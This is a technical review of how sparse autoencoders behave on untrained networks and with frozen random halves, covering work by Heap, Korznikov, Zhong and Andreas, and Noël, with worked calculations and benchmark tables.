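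For whole networks, Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, proved that random Gaussian weights approximately preserve distances between data points. They also argued that such networks treat points from the same class differently from points of different classes, which would make a random network a sorter of concepts. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) disputes that part, and the arithmetic supports the objection. For a wide random ReLU layer, scaled to keep lengths the same, two inputs at angle $\theta$ come out with cosine

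$$\frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

The untrained layer shrinks the squared distance between two points 10 degrees apart by about 4%, and between two points at right angles by about 32%, so it pulls unrelated points together more than related ones. It preserves distinctions already present in the input but does not help form a category such as "animals".

### Words as ready-made features

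Text is already a very sparse code before the network processes it. Each token enters as one row of the embedding table, so $z$ has one entry per vocabulary item, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Mendel points out in the forum notes *jake mendel's shortform* that the rows of the embedding matrix are therefore one known sparse basis for its activations. He finds this basis unsatisfactory as an account of a trained embedding because training adds structure to the table, but that objection doesn't apply to random embeddings.

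Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, far more than any Pythia model has dimensions, but random vectors interfere very little. If two vectors of length 1 have random coordinates of variance $1/d$, their cosine is a sum of $d$ products, each with variance $1/d^2$, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$. The table lists this value, the cosine to the closest of the 50,000 other tokens, and the size of the SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained.

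| Model | Dimensions | Typical cosine | Closest other token | SAE latents | Latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.044 | about 0.19 | 32,768 | 0.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.036 | about 0.15 | 49,152 | 1.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.016 | about 0.07 | 262,144 | 5.2 |

In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, a latent could have an encoder that points along the random embedding of "stop" and a threshold of 0.5. Its activation before the threshold would be 1 on "stop" and at most about 0.07 on any other token, so it would fire only on "stop", and "the word stop" would describe it perfectly.

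The layers after the embedding mix in other tokens. At initialization, attention is close to a plain average over the preceding text. The average of 100 unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.1, so if the layer adds its output to the current word's vector instead of replacing it, the word's vector is still about ten times longer than the addition. Thirty-two such additions in unrelated directions would have a combined length of about 0.57, still less than the word's own vector. This rough estimate ignores the MLP layers and assumes that each layer keeps the scale of its input.

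Without that addition, called a residual connection, the network would lose the word. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes how networks made only of self-attention drive all tokens towards the same vector, at a rate double exponential in the number of layers. Sufficiently strong residual connections prevent this. So whether the network preserves the word depends on the architecture and the scale of the initial weights.

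*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a protein language model whose tokens are amino acids, and compared the latents with 433 annotated biological concepts, such as binding sites. Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept. When the model's weights were shuffled, no latents matched a concept, but hundreds were strongly associated with a single type of amino acid. A protein model has only about twenty common tokens, so a random network can easily keep them apart, and the SAE recovered token identity.

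The last column of the table may explain why small random models scored lower. Heap and colleagues found that scores rose with model size for every variant except the noise control, and they speculate that latents become more specific as SAEs grow. By token count, Pythia-6.9B has enough latents for every token to have several, whereas in Pythia-70M some tokens have to share latents, and a latent that fires on three unrelated words is harder to describe.

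Nobody has directly tested whether the number of latents per vocabulary token explains why these features are describable, and two of Heap and colleagues' checks on SAE settings are evidence against it. The metrics stayed stable on Pythia-160M when the number of latents per token rose from 0.25 to 2, and autointerpretability scores on Pythia-1B were similar even with a dictionary of only 4,096 latents. This may be because a few thousand common tokens make up most of any text, so even a small dictionary can have a latent for each of the important ones. The number of latents per token is probably a minor factor at most.

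### The toy experiments

Heap and colleagues tested their hypotheses on much simpler systems than a transformer. The simplest has three features in two dimensions, like the case above. They drew 10,000 sets of three feature strengths from a heavy-tailed distribution in which half the values are below 1 and one in a hundred is above 99, so one feature is usually much stronger than the others. They projected each set into two dimensions and passed it through a random two-layer MLP with eight hidden units. When they mapped the outputs back to three numbers, the points still lay along distinct arms, with fewer points between the arms than before. The arms support preservation and the emptier gaps suggest amplification, but this evidence comes from a single plot of a tiny network.

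A larger experiment follows the method of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), with 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions and about five features active on each data point. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with the $\ell_1$ penalty on 10,000 such points, using ten random seeds.

Because they had made the features themselves, they could check whether the SAE found them. Their measure is the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true feature $f_i$, it takes the cosine with the closest of the SAE's decoder directions $w_j$, and then it averages over the $n_s$ features:

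$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s} \max_j \cos(f_i, w_j)$$

If the best matches for three features have cosines of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.41, the MMCS is 0.78. A perfect dictionary scores 1. A dictionary of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions scores about 0.19, because that is the typical cosine between a feature and the nearest random direction. Surplus latents never lower the score, so a dictionary with a high MMCS contains the true features but may also contain latents that aren't true features.

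For a middle range of penalty strengths, SAEs with enough latents recovered the features almost perfectly, which shows that the method works on data that really are in superposition.

MMCS can't be used after the random MLP because the network's nonlinearity leaves no list of true directions to compare with. Heap and colleagues instead measured superposition indirectly, by training SAEs at many penalty strengths and plotting explained variance against sparsity. They took a sparser code at the same explained variance as evidence of more superposition in the data. As a control, they used Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features.

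| Data | Compared with | Result | Hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy features | Gaussian data | Much sparser | Neither (it checks the measure) |
| Toy features after the random MLP | Gaussian data after the random MLP | Only slightly sparser | Random layers add sparsity |
| GloVe word vectors | Gaussian data | Sparser, but by less than the toy features | Preservation, weakly |
| GloVe vectors and their control after the random MLP | The same data before it | Both sparser | Random layers add sparsity |

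GloVe is an older method that learns a fixed vector for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. The comparison in the table used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for 400,000 words and a single random seed. Heap and colleagues also ran the procedure on Pythia's embedding matrices.

The results somewhat favor amplification, since a random MLP made even Gaussian data look sparser. But the indirect measure may instead reflect uneven variance, because a random matrix stretches some directions far more than others. If Gaussian data have equal variance in every direction, multiplying them by a large random square matrix leaves about 89% of the variance in half of the directions. An SAE could then reach a given explained variance with fewer latents by ignoring the weak directions. The MLP in these experiments has a hidden layer four times as wide as its input, which reduces this effect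 but does not remove it. A Gaussian control with the same uneven variance as the MLP's output would help separate the two explanations.

The GloVe comparison also leaves out the main kind of sparsity in a language model's input. It presents each word vector once and tests whether the vectors are sums of a few shared components. In running text, the same few thousand vectors keep recurring, and an SAE can learn each one as a single feature. The randomized Pythia models scored as well with random embeddings as with trained ones, so high scores can't require shared components of meaning.

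Heap and colleagues found some evidence for each hypothesis and left open which one predominates in transformers. The noise control from their Pythia experiments can't settle the question because it used a trained network's layers, so it doesn't directly measure how much sparsity random layers add.

### Structure that random layers add

Other research confirms that a random network does more than relay its input, though none of it yet identifies features that an SAE would find. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) analyses transformers with random value matrices, the weights that determine what attention copies between tokens. Earlier theories assumed fixed weights and predicted that all the tokens in a deep network would gather at one point. The paper proves that random initialization prevents this and can instead drive two tokens towards opposite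 directions. Its theorems describe the limit of infinitely many layers, so they show that random transformers can arrange tokens in patterns absent from the text, but not how strong the effect is in a network with 6 or 32 layers.

The network's architecture also affects what gets added. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney et al. (2024) sampled networks with random weights and found that the functions they compute are very unevenly distributed in complexity. ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalization influence whether simple functions predominate, and other designs can favour complex ones. Results from random Pythia models may therefore not hold for other architectures.

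One tempting piece of evidence for amplification doesn't apply. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) derives a formula showing that the outputs of random networks become heavier-tailed with depth. For a linear network with $l$ layers of width $m$, the kurtosis is

$$3\left(\frac{m+2}{m}\right)^{l-1}$$

where 3 is the Gaussian value. That describes one input and many random draws of the weights, whereas an SAE sees one draw of the weights and many inputs. The effect is also tiny at realistic widths. With 32 layers of width 4,096, the excess kurtosis would be about 0.05.

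### Training only the embeddings

A random transformer can do more than pass words along if someone chooses its inputs carefully. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the layers of two-layer transformers at their random initial weights. They trained only the embeddings and the unembedding, which turns the final activations into predictions. The tasks were:

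- adding two numbers modulo 199
- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the sequence (needle in a haystack)
- adding ten-digit numbers
- judging whether parentheses balance

The table gives median test accuracy over ten runs, for networks of width 1,024.

| Task | Everything trained | Embeddings and unembedding trained | Only the unembedding trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
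| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

In the haystack task, the random network's attention resembled the induction heads found in trained models. These heads look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In modular addition, the learned embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks. Zhong and Andreas explain these results by *subspace selection*, in which training the embeddings steers the activations into a few dimensions where the random layers already happen to compute the right function.

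Random networks have limited abilities. When a random network had to imitate another small transformer, its error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32 dimensions. A random network memorized 4.5% of a table of arbitrary facts, while a fully trained network of the same size memorized 80.5%. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random network 512 dimensions wide wrote mostly grammatical sentences, but it predicted the text only about as well as a fully trained network 32 dimensions wide.

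The last column of the table is the most relevant to SAEs on random networks. Its inputs and layers are both random, and training can only read out what the final activations contain. An SAE on a fully random transformer is similarly limited. On modular addition the linear readout scored 0.4%, about the 0.5% expected from guessing, so it could not learn the sum of the two numbers from the activations in a way that generalized. This fits the word detectors that Heap and colleagues found. The random layers can support richer computation, but embeddings that weren't tuned to them don't produce it. This also applies to Heap and colleagues' variant with trained embeddings, because those embeddings were trained with different layers.

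The results also make it less clear what counts as "untrained". A network with random layers can carry out an algorithm if its embeddings are trained to suit those layers, so an SAE might find features of that algorithm in it. Zhong and Andreas suggest trying dictionary methods and automated neuron labelling on such models.

### Whether the SAE is describing the random network correctly

Heap and colleagues raise a counterargument to their own result. A random network performs a simple computation, preserving or amplifying the sparse structure of its input, and an SAE that returns word detectors may be interpreting that computation faithfully. If so, the high scores for random networks aren't errors.

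The reply is a good defence of SAEs as a method. If a random network's activations consist mostly of a vector for the current word, an SAE should return a dictionary of word directions. But the reply doesn't make a high score evidence of learning, and it doesn't cover descriptions that add a meaning the network doesn't track, as with the "old" latent.

Retraining an SAE on a random network also changes which latents it finds. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAE seeds on both a trained and a randomly initialized GPT-2. On the random network, the latents could still get high detection scores, but few of them recurred from one seed to the next. On the trained network, a large share recurred over a wide range of similarity thresholds for counting a match. Pure preservation seems to predict that latents would recur on the random network too, since the directions in $WD$ are fixed once the network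 is, and every SAE should find them.

Dictionary size may reconcile the two. GPT-2 also has about 50,000 tokens, and Gerasimov and colleagues' standard SAE has 16,384 latents, or one for every three tokens. An SAE of that size has to leave out many words or combine unrelated ones, and random embeddings don't favor any particular grouping. Different seeds would then leave out or combine different words, but each latent would still have a describable list of words. If this is right, recurrence on the random network should rise steeply once the dictionary has several latents per token.

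A related comparison gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and on a copy with random layers and trained embeddings. Average explained variance was similar, at 0.75 and 0.71. The study then paired latents across the two dictionaries and found very little similarity in how they were arranged. It concludes that the similarities it finds between trained models reflect their computation and not just the sparsity of text. But only about 1% of the pairs passed the study's filters, compared with 20–30% for public SAEs trained on far more data, so undertrained SAEs could account for some of the mismatch.

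## Sparse autoencoders with parts frozen at random values

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much of an SAE's score on a trained network depends on what the SAE itself learned. Training an SAE on a random network doesn't measure this, because it shows only how much of a score can come from the text and the architecture. They instead kept the trained network and the usual training recipe but froze one half of the SAE at random values. The study, first posted in February 2026 and since revised, also includes an experiment on synthetic data, where the correct features are known.

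### What each variant can still learn

Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of each SAE:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change. The encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions start random and can move. After every training step, any direction whose cosine with its starting point has dropped below 0.8 goes back to that limit. The encoder trains normally.
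- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only each latent's threshold and its decoder direction.

The random directions are of two kinds. "Iso" directions are uniformly random. "Cov" directions are sampled from a Gaussian with the same covariance as 100,000 real activation vectors, then scaled to length 1. Cov directions favour the directions along which the trained network's activations vary most, which are the ones PCA would find, so they contain some information about that network. The main comparisons use whichever kind worked better for each variant, which was cov for the frozen decoder and iso for the other two.

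The SAEs read the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32. Their expansion factor is 32, which gives 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Each SAE trained on 500 million tokens of web text, which took about 12 hours on one GPU. The restricted and unrestricted versions started from the same weights and trained on the same data in the same order.

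Most of the results concern two modern SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, so the average number of active latents per token is fixed but the number can vary from token to token. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

### The RAVEL editing test

Korznikov and colleagues compared the SAEs on explained variance, description scores, sparse probing and causal editing. The editing test was RAVEL (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which measures whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing others.

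Suppose the goal is to make a model place Paris in Japan. The model is run on a prompt such as "Paris is in the country of", and the SAE encodes the activations at "Paris". It also encodes the activations at "Tokyo" from another sentence. A mask selects which latents take their values from Tokyo, and the rest keep their values from Paris. The decoder turns this mixture into an activation vector, which replaces the original at "Paris", and the model completes the prompt. It should now answer "Japan", but after the same edit it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

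The score averages two rates:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute where the answer changes to the other entity's. Iso is the share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same.

An edit can score about 0.5 on this scale without changing anything. Such an edit has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of about 1, because the test uses facts the model already gets right. Replacing everything about Paris with Tokyo has a Cause of at most 1 and an Iso near 0, so it also scores about 0.5 or less. On Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues scored about 0.40 by replacing the whole activation vector, 0.47 to 0.49 with SAEs, and 0.60 to 0.66 with their best supervised method.

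In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues choose the latents by training the mask on 7,000 examples with known answers and scoring it on 3,000 others. The mask has one adjustable value per latent, so for Gemma it has 73,728, about ten times the number of training examples. The score therefore depends on both the dictionary and the supervised search through it, and that search can also help a random dictionary. They also leave out the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so a poor reconstruction can disturb the model's other answers and push the score below 0.5. As an upper reference point, they report 0.87 for a supervised method that learns its own directions.

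### Scores at Gemma's layer 12

The table shows the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents per token. The description score is the average accuracy over 200 latents from a single run. The other numbers are averages over three random seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Description score | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
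| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder (cov) | 0.570 | no average in the text | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder (iso) | 0.430 | no average in the text | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder (iso) | 0.475 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues write in their abstract that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These baseline scores come from different variants. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.554 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but only 0.659 on probing. No single variant comes as close to the trained SAE on every measure as these figures imply. Taking the best of several noisy baselines for each measure also makes the gap look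 smaller than it is.

The other SAE designs show a similar pattern. With JumpReLU, the soft-frozen decoder reaches an explained variance of 0.789, compared with 0.852 for full training. The soft-frozen version reconstructs about as well as a fully trained SAE of the older ReLU design.

### Significance by variant

Korznikov and colleagues compared the trained SAE with five frozen versions across two SAE designs and three layers, for a total of 30 comparisons on each measure. In one-sided t-tests on three seeds, the trained SAE scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing with one latent, and 20 on editing.

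The significant results are easier to interpret when counted separately for each variant. The frozen encoder and the frozen decoder each have 12 comparisons, because Korznikov and colleagues drew their random directions in both ways.

| Variant | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Frozen decoder | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
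| Soft-frozen decoder | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Of the 19 probing and editing comparisons with no significant difference, 10 involved the soft-frozen decoder, the least random variant. The trained SAE nearly always beat the frozen encoder. On editing, only the trained JumpReLU SAEs at Gemma's layer 19 ever failed to beat a variant with a fully frozen encoder or decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues say roughly a quarter of the probing and editing comparisons are not significant, but the count is 19 of 60, which is closer to a third. A non-significant gap doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good, because three seeds give little statistical power. Probing scores often vary by about 0.03 between seeds, and with that much variation a gap would have to be around 0.055 to be significant.

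The gaps are wider when the probe can use five latents. Korznikov and colleagues use this version to answer the objection that an SAE might represent a concept with a small group of latents instead of one. If so, a trained SAE should do better when the probe can combine several. It leads the best frozen version by 3.0% to 7.9%, or 0.026 to 0.071 in accuracy, which they call only marginal evidence. This lead is above 0.012, the smallest reliable difference in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, although that threshold doesn't include variation between training runs. The lead over the iso version of the frozen encoder is about 0.08 to 0.12. The five-latent results therefore favour the trained SAE more than "marginal" suggests.

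### What a random dictionary reconstructs without learning

A rough calculation, which is not in the study, suggests that the encoder needed to learn very little to reach an explained variance of 0.43 with frozen random directions.

Take any activation vector, measured from the average. Its cosine with a random direction in 2,304 dimensions is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.021$. The 160 closest of 73,728 random directions have cosines $c_i$ of about 0.066. If the reconstruction adds up these directions, each weighted in proportion to its cosine, the share of the vector's squared length that it captures is about

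$$\frac{A}{1+A}, \qquad A = \sum_{i=1}^{160} c_i^2 \approx 0.7$$

which is 0.41. The same calculation for Llama, with 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 directions, gives 0.30. The BatchTopK SAEs with iso frozen decoders actually scored 0.430 and 0.404 on Gemma's two layers and 0.268 on Llama.

An encoder that activates the nearest random directions would therefore do about as well as the trained encoder. The calculation doesn't depend on how the activations are distributed, because the directions are uniformly random. For an SAE of this size and sparsity on Gemma, an explained variance of about 0.4 is a more realistic baseline than zero, though the trained SAE's 0.852 is far above it.

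When the random directions are drawn with the same covariance as the activations, the frozen decoder's score for BatchTopK rises to between 0.43 and 0.57, because more of the dictionary then points where the activations vary.

### Which half of the SAE the scores measure

Description scores and sparse probing depend only on the latents' activations, which the encoder determines. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder can therefore score as well as one with a trained decoder on both tests, even if the frozen decoder's directions are meaningless.

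*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tests this directly on a public Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, also at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One altered copy has its decoder directions shuffled, so every latent fires as before but adds another latent's direction. Another has random encoder and decoder weights and a single threshold, set to keep the average number of active latents the same as in the original. The study used a reduced test set, so these scores are comparable only with one another.

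| SAE | Description score | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Both halves random | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder leaves the description and probing scores unchanged but ruins the editing score. This explains much of why the frozen decoder did relatively well on probing and badly on editing.

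The SAE with two random halves scores well below the original on all three tests. On the description test it does no better than always answering "doesn't fire", which scores about 71%. So a large random dictionary is not enough to score well, and the frozen SAEs that do score well each have a trained half.

It is less obvious why a trained encoder has describable latents when its decoder is random. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to pick a good small set from a large random dictionary, but they don't claim to have confirmed this. It could plausibly work because similar tokens have similar activations, so the best 160 random directions for one token would mostly be the best for similar tokens too. A latent whose random direction suits the activations of words about deadlines would then fire on most such words. Its firing pattern would reflect a real cluster in the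 trained network's activations, though its decoder direction would fit that cluster only crudely.

If so, the frozen decoder's success leaves open whether a trained SAE's firing patterns are meaningful. It does undermine the inference from a good description score to the claim that the latent's decoder direction is the direction that represents the concept in the network. People make that inference whenever they label a latent from its top examples and then steer the model by adding its decoder direction.

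Of the three variants, the frozen encoder is the closest to the random directions scored in earlier experiments. Each latent fires when the activations lie far enough along a random direction, and training sets the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues had given random directions a simple threshold, which left open whether learning a threshold for each latent would work better. With learned thresholds, only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. So thresholds explain some high scores, but most random directions are still not easy to describe.

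Korznikov and colleagues also read the snippets for the top-scoring latents in their sample of 200. In the SAEs with a soft-frozen decoder or a frozen encoder, these included latents for time expressions about deadlines, for measurements, and for "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The restricted SAEs therefore contain some describable latents, but these examples don't show how common such latents are, because the team chose them for their high scores. Some latents in a dictionary of this size will match a concept by chance.

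The frozen encoder's sparse probing scores look more competitive than they are because guessing already gives 0.50. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 on the same layer of Gemma without a dictionary, by letting the probe use the best single coordinate of the residual stream. The frozen encoder scored 0.638 with BatchTopK and 0.635 with JumpReLU. It therefore does no better than the raw activations on this test, whereas the trained SAE beats them by about 0.05 to 0.07.

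### Editing scores in later layers

On the editing test, the SAE variants score differently at layer 12 of Gemma but nearly the same at the other two layers. At layer 12, the BatchTopK SAE's score exceeds 0.5 by 0.22 when fully trained, by 0.14 with a frozen encoder, and by about 0.06 with a frozen decoder.

| Layer (BatchTopK) | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Other frozen versions |
|---|---|---|---|
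| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.400 to 0.641 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.491 to 0.493 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.533 | 0.519 | 0.482 to 0.492 |

One of the Llama SAEs, a JumpReLU SAE with a cov frozen decoder, collapsed in training, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a chance-level probing accuracy of 0.500. Yet its editing score was 0.485, the same as that of a frozen-decoder SAE that had not collapsed, and only 0.042 below the fully trained SAE's 0.527.

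This is probably because the edit comes too late. RAVEL changes the activations at the entity's last token, but by the later layers the model may already have copied what it needs about Paris to the token where it will answer. Changing the activations at "Paris" would then have little effect, and the score would stay near 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues saw the same problem in a spelling test, where removing latents at the original token had no effect in later layers because the information had already moved. The poor reconstructions also fit this explanation. At Gemma's layer 12, an SAE with an explained variance of 0.112 scored 0.400, well below 0.5, so its errors affected the answer, whereas on Llama a complete collapse in reconstruction barely changed the score.

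According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, SAEBench's version of RAVEL has entities and prompts fixed for Gemma-2-2B only. Testing Llama therefore requires either modifying the code or using facts selected for Gemma-2-2B.

Ties in these two layers are almost no evidence of whether a frozen SAE edits as well as a trained one. The trained SAE's significant wins there are also weak evidence in its favour, since the gaps are at most about 0.05. These layers account for 12 of the 20 significant editing results. The informative comparison is at layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE beat every SAE with a fully frozen half and tied with the one whose decoder was soft-frozen.

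When more latents were active, the soft-frozen decoder beat the fully trained SAE. At 320 active latents per token, it reached 0.78, while the trained SAE stayed between about 0.72 and 0.74. This comparison is the strongest evidence against the benchmarks, so it matters how random the soft-frozen decoder is.

### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

Korznikov and colleagues argue from geometry that the soft-frozen decoder can't learn the network's features. A direction with a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point lies within 37 degrees of it, which confines it to a cap on the sphere of possible directions. The chance that an arbitrary feature direction falls inside a given cap is at most

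$$\exp\left(-\frac{n\tau^2}{2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{2304 \times 0.8^2}{2}\right) \approx 6 \times 10^{-321}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\tau$ is the minimum cosine. Even with 73,728 caps, the chance that any of them contains the feature is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the SAE's good scores must come from combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments".

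The bound is correct, but it only rules out a latent pointing exactly along the feature. A latent can still get much closer to the feature than chance. Let $s$ be a latent's starting direction and $f$ a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

$$v = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,f$$

also has length 1. Its cosine with $s$ is 0.8, so the constraint allows it, and its cosine with $f$ is 0.6. The typical cosine between two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions is about 0.02, so the latent can align with any perpendicular feature almost 30 times as well as chance. Korznikov and colleagues don't make this calculation. If the latent whose start is nearest to the feature does the moving, it begins at a cosine of about 0.09 and can reach about 0.67. A match of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature is still out of reach for a single latent.

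Several latents together could align with a feature better than one can. If four latents with unrelated starting directions each lean towards the same feature as far as the constraint allows, and fire with equal strength, their sum has a cosine of about 0.83 with that feature. An SAE with 160 latents active on each token could do this, but nobody has checked whether soft-frozen SAEs do.

Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the constraint by raising the minimum cosine. The table adds the frozen decoder, where the minimum cosine is 1, and the highest cosine that a latent can reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. All scores are for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, with iso starting directions.

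| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest angle moved | Highest cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | any | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0° | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

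They take the fact that probing and editing scores hardly fall as the constraint tightens from 0.80 to 0.95 as further evidence that the scores are insensitive to feature learning. The last two rows suggest a different reading of the editing scores. Letting the directions move by just 18 degrees raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691 and editing from 0.562 to 0.681. Small movements of the decoder therefore improve both scores substantially, and an SAE that can make them has learned something about the network's activations. Probing doesn't improve at all when the directions move, as expected of a test that ignores the decoder.

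### The lazy-training hypothesis

Korznikov and colleagues chose the 0.8 limit based on how an ordinary JumpReLU SAE changed during training. After 5% of training, explained variance had already reached 0.80, against a final value of 0.86, while most decoder directions had barely moved from their random starts. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82, and they describe the cosines between the decoder directions and their starting directions as still concentrated near 0.8.

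They hypothesize that SAEs undergo lazy training, in which a network reduces its loss while its weights stay close to their starting values. If so, a trained SAE's dictionary would be a slightly adjusted version of its random starting dictionary, and calling its latents discoveries would be misleading.

Their evidence covers only the first tenth of training, and a direction could move much further after that. Full training also reaches significantly higher explained variance than soft-frozen training in all six comparisons, so some directions must benefit from moving beyond the limit.

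In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) directly measures how far decoder directions move from their starting values during training, and the results go against the hypothesis. Noël trained TopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 12 million tokens, all from the same starting weights. With a free decoder, the median cosine between a decoder direction and its start was 0.231 (an angle of about 77 degrees). When each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its start, the median was 0.800, so at least half of the directions were at the limit and would presumably have moved further without it.

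These directions moved much further than the ones Korznikov and colleagues observed, after about half as many tokens as their 5% mark. The two set-ups differ in SAE design, training text and other ways, and nobody has determined which difference matters. Lazy training may occur in some set-ups, but it isn't a general property of SAEs. The directions still somewhat resemble their starting points, since 0.231 is about 11 times the typical cosine between unrelated directions.

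Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of random seeds supports the same conclusion. Many of the latents in their GPT-2 SAEs recurred across seeds, with a match defined as a cosine of at least 0.7. The soft-frozen decoder requires each latent to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. If latents from two seeds moved towards the same feature within that limit, their cosine with each other in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would be only about 0.5 at best, too low to count as a match. Many of the recurring latents must therefore have moved further than the soft-frozen decoder allows.

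Other SAEs depend more on their starting weights. Noël cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. The direction of a latent that appears in only one SAE could well come largely from its random initialization, so the hypothesis may hold for only some latents in a dictionary.

### Random SAEs on an image model

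Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. They took public SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 and built a copy of each with the same architecture but random weights. These copies have no trained part, unlike the frozen variants.

They then picked latents that fire on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. For each latent, they looked at images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at the 100th, 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of its activation. Including weaker activations makes this a better test than looking only at the top images.

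Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones. In layers 5 and 7, many trained latents were ambiguous, and Korznikov and colleagues say that the difference from the random SAEs is not always sharp. They judged the images by eye and report no scores, so the comparison doesn't measure the size of the difference. It mainly confirms that looking at images for a few latents is a poor way to tell a trained SAE from a random one.

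### Using frozen SAEs as a control

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train all three frozen variants with the same data and settings, and compare the new SAE with them on the measures used to support the claim. They advise using several seeds and judging the gap on each measure separately instead of giving the SAE a single pass or fail. Each SAE on Gemma takes about 12 hours of GPU time, so the three controls add about 36 hours per seed. Researchers have started to use such controls. For example, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trains five SAEs with random decoders alongside five ordinary ones, on activations for image tokens.

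Noël removed a single latent's contribution from the residual stream and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed, a test that Korznikov and colleagues did not use. By this measure, the latents of the trained SAE had about 1.19 times the effect of those in a soft-frozen SAE and about 2.1 times the effect of those in an untrained one. The gap between the trained and soft-frozen SAEs is modest (p = 0.02), but it appears on a test that depends on the decoder.

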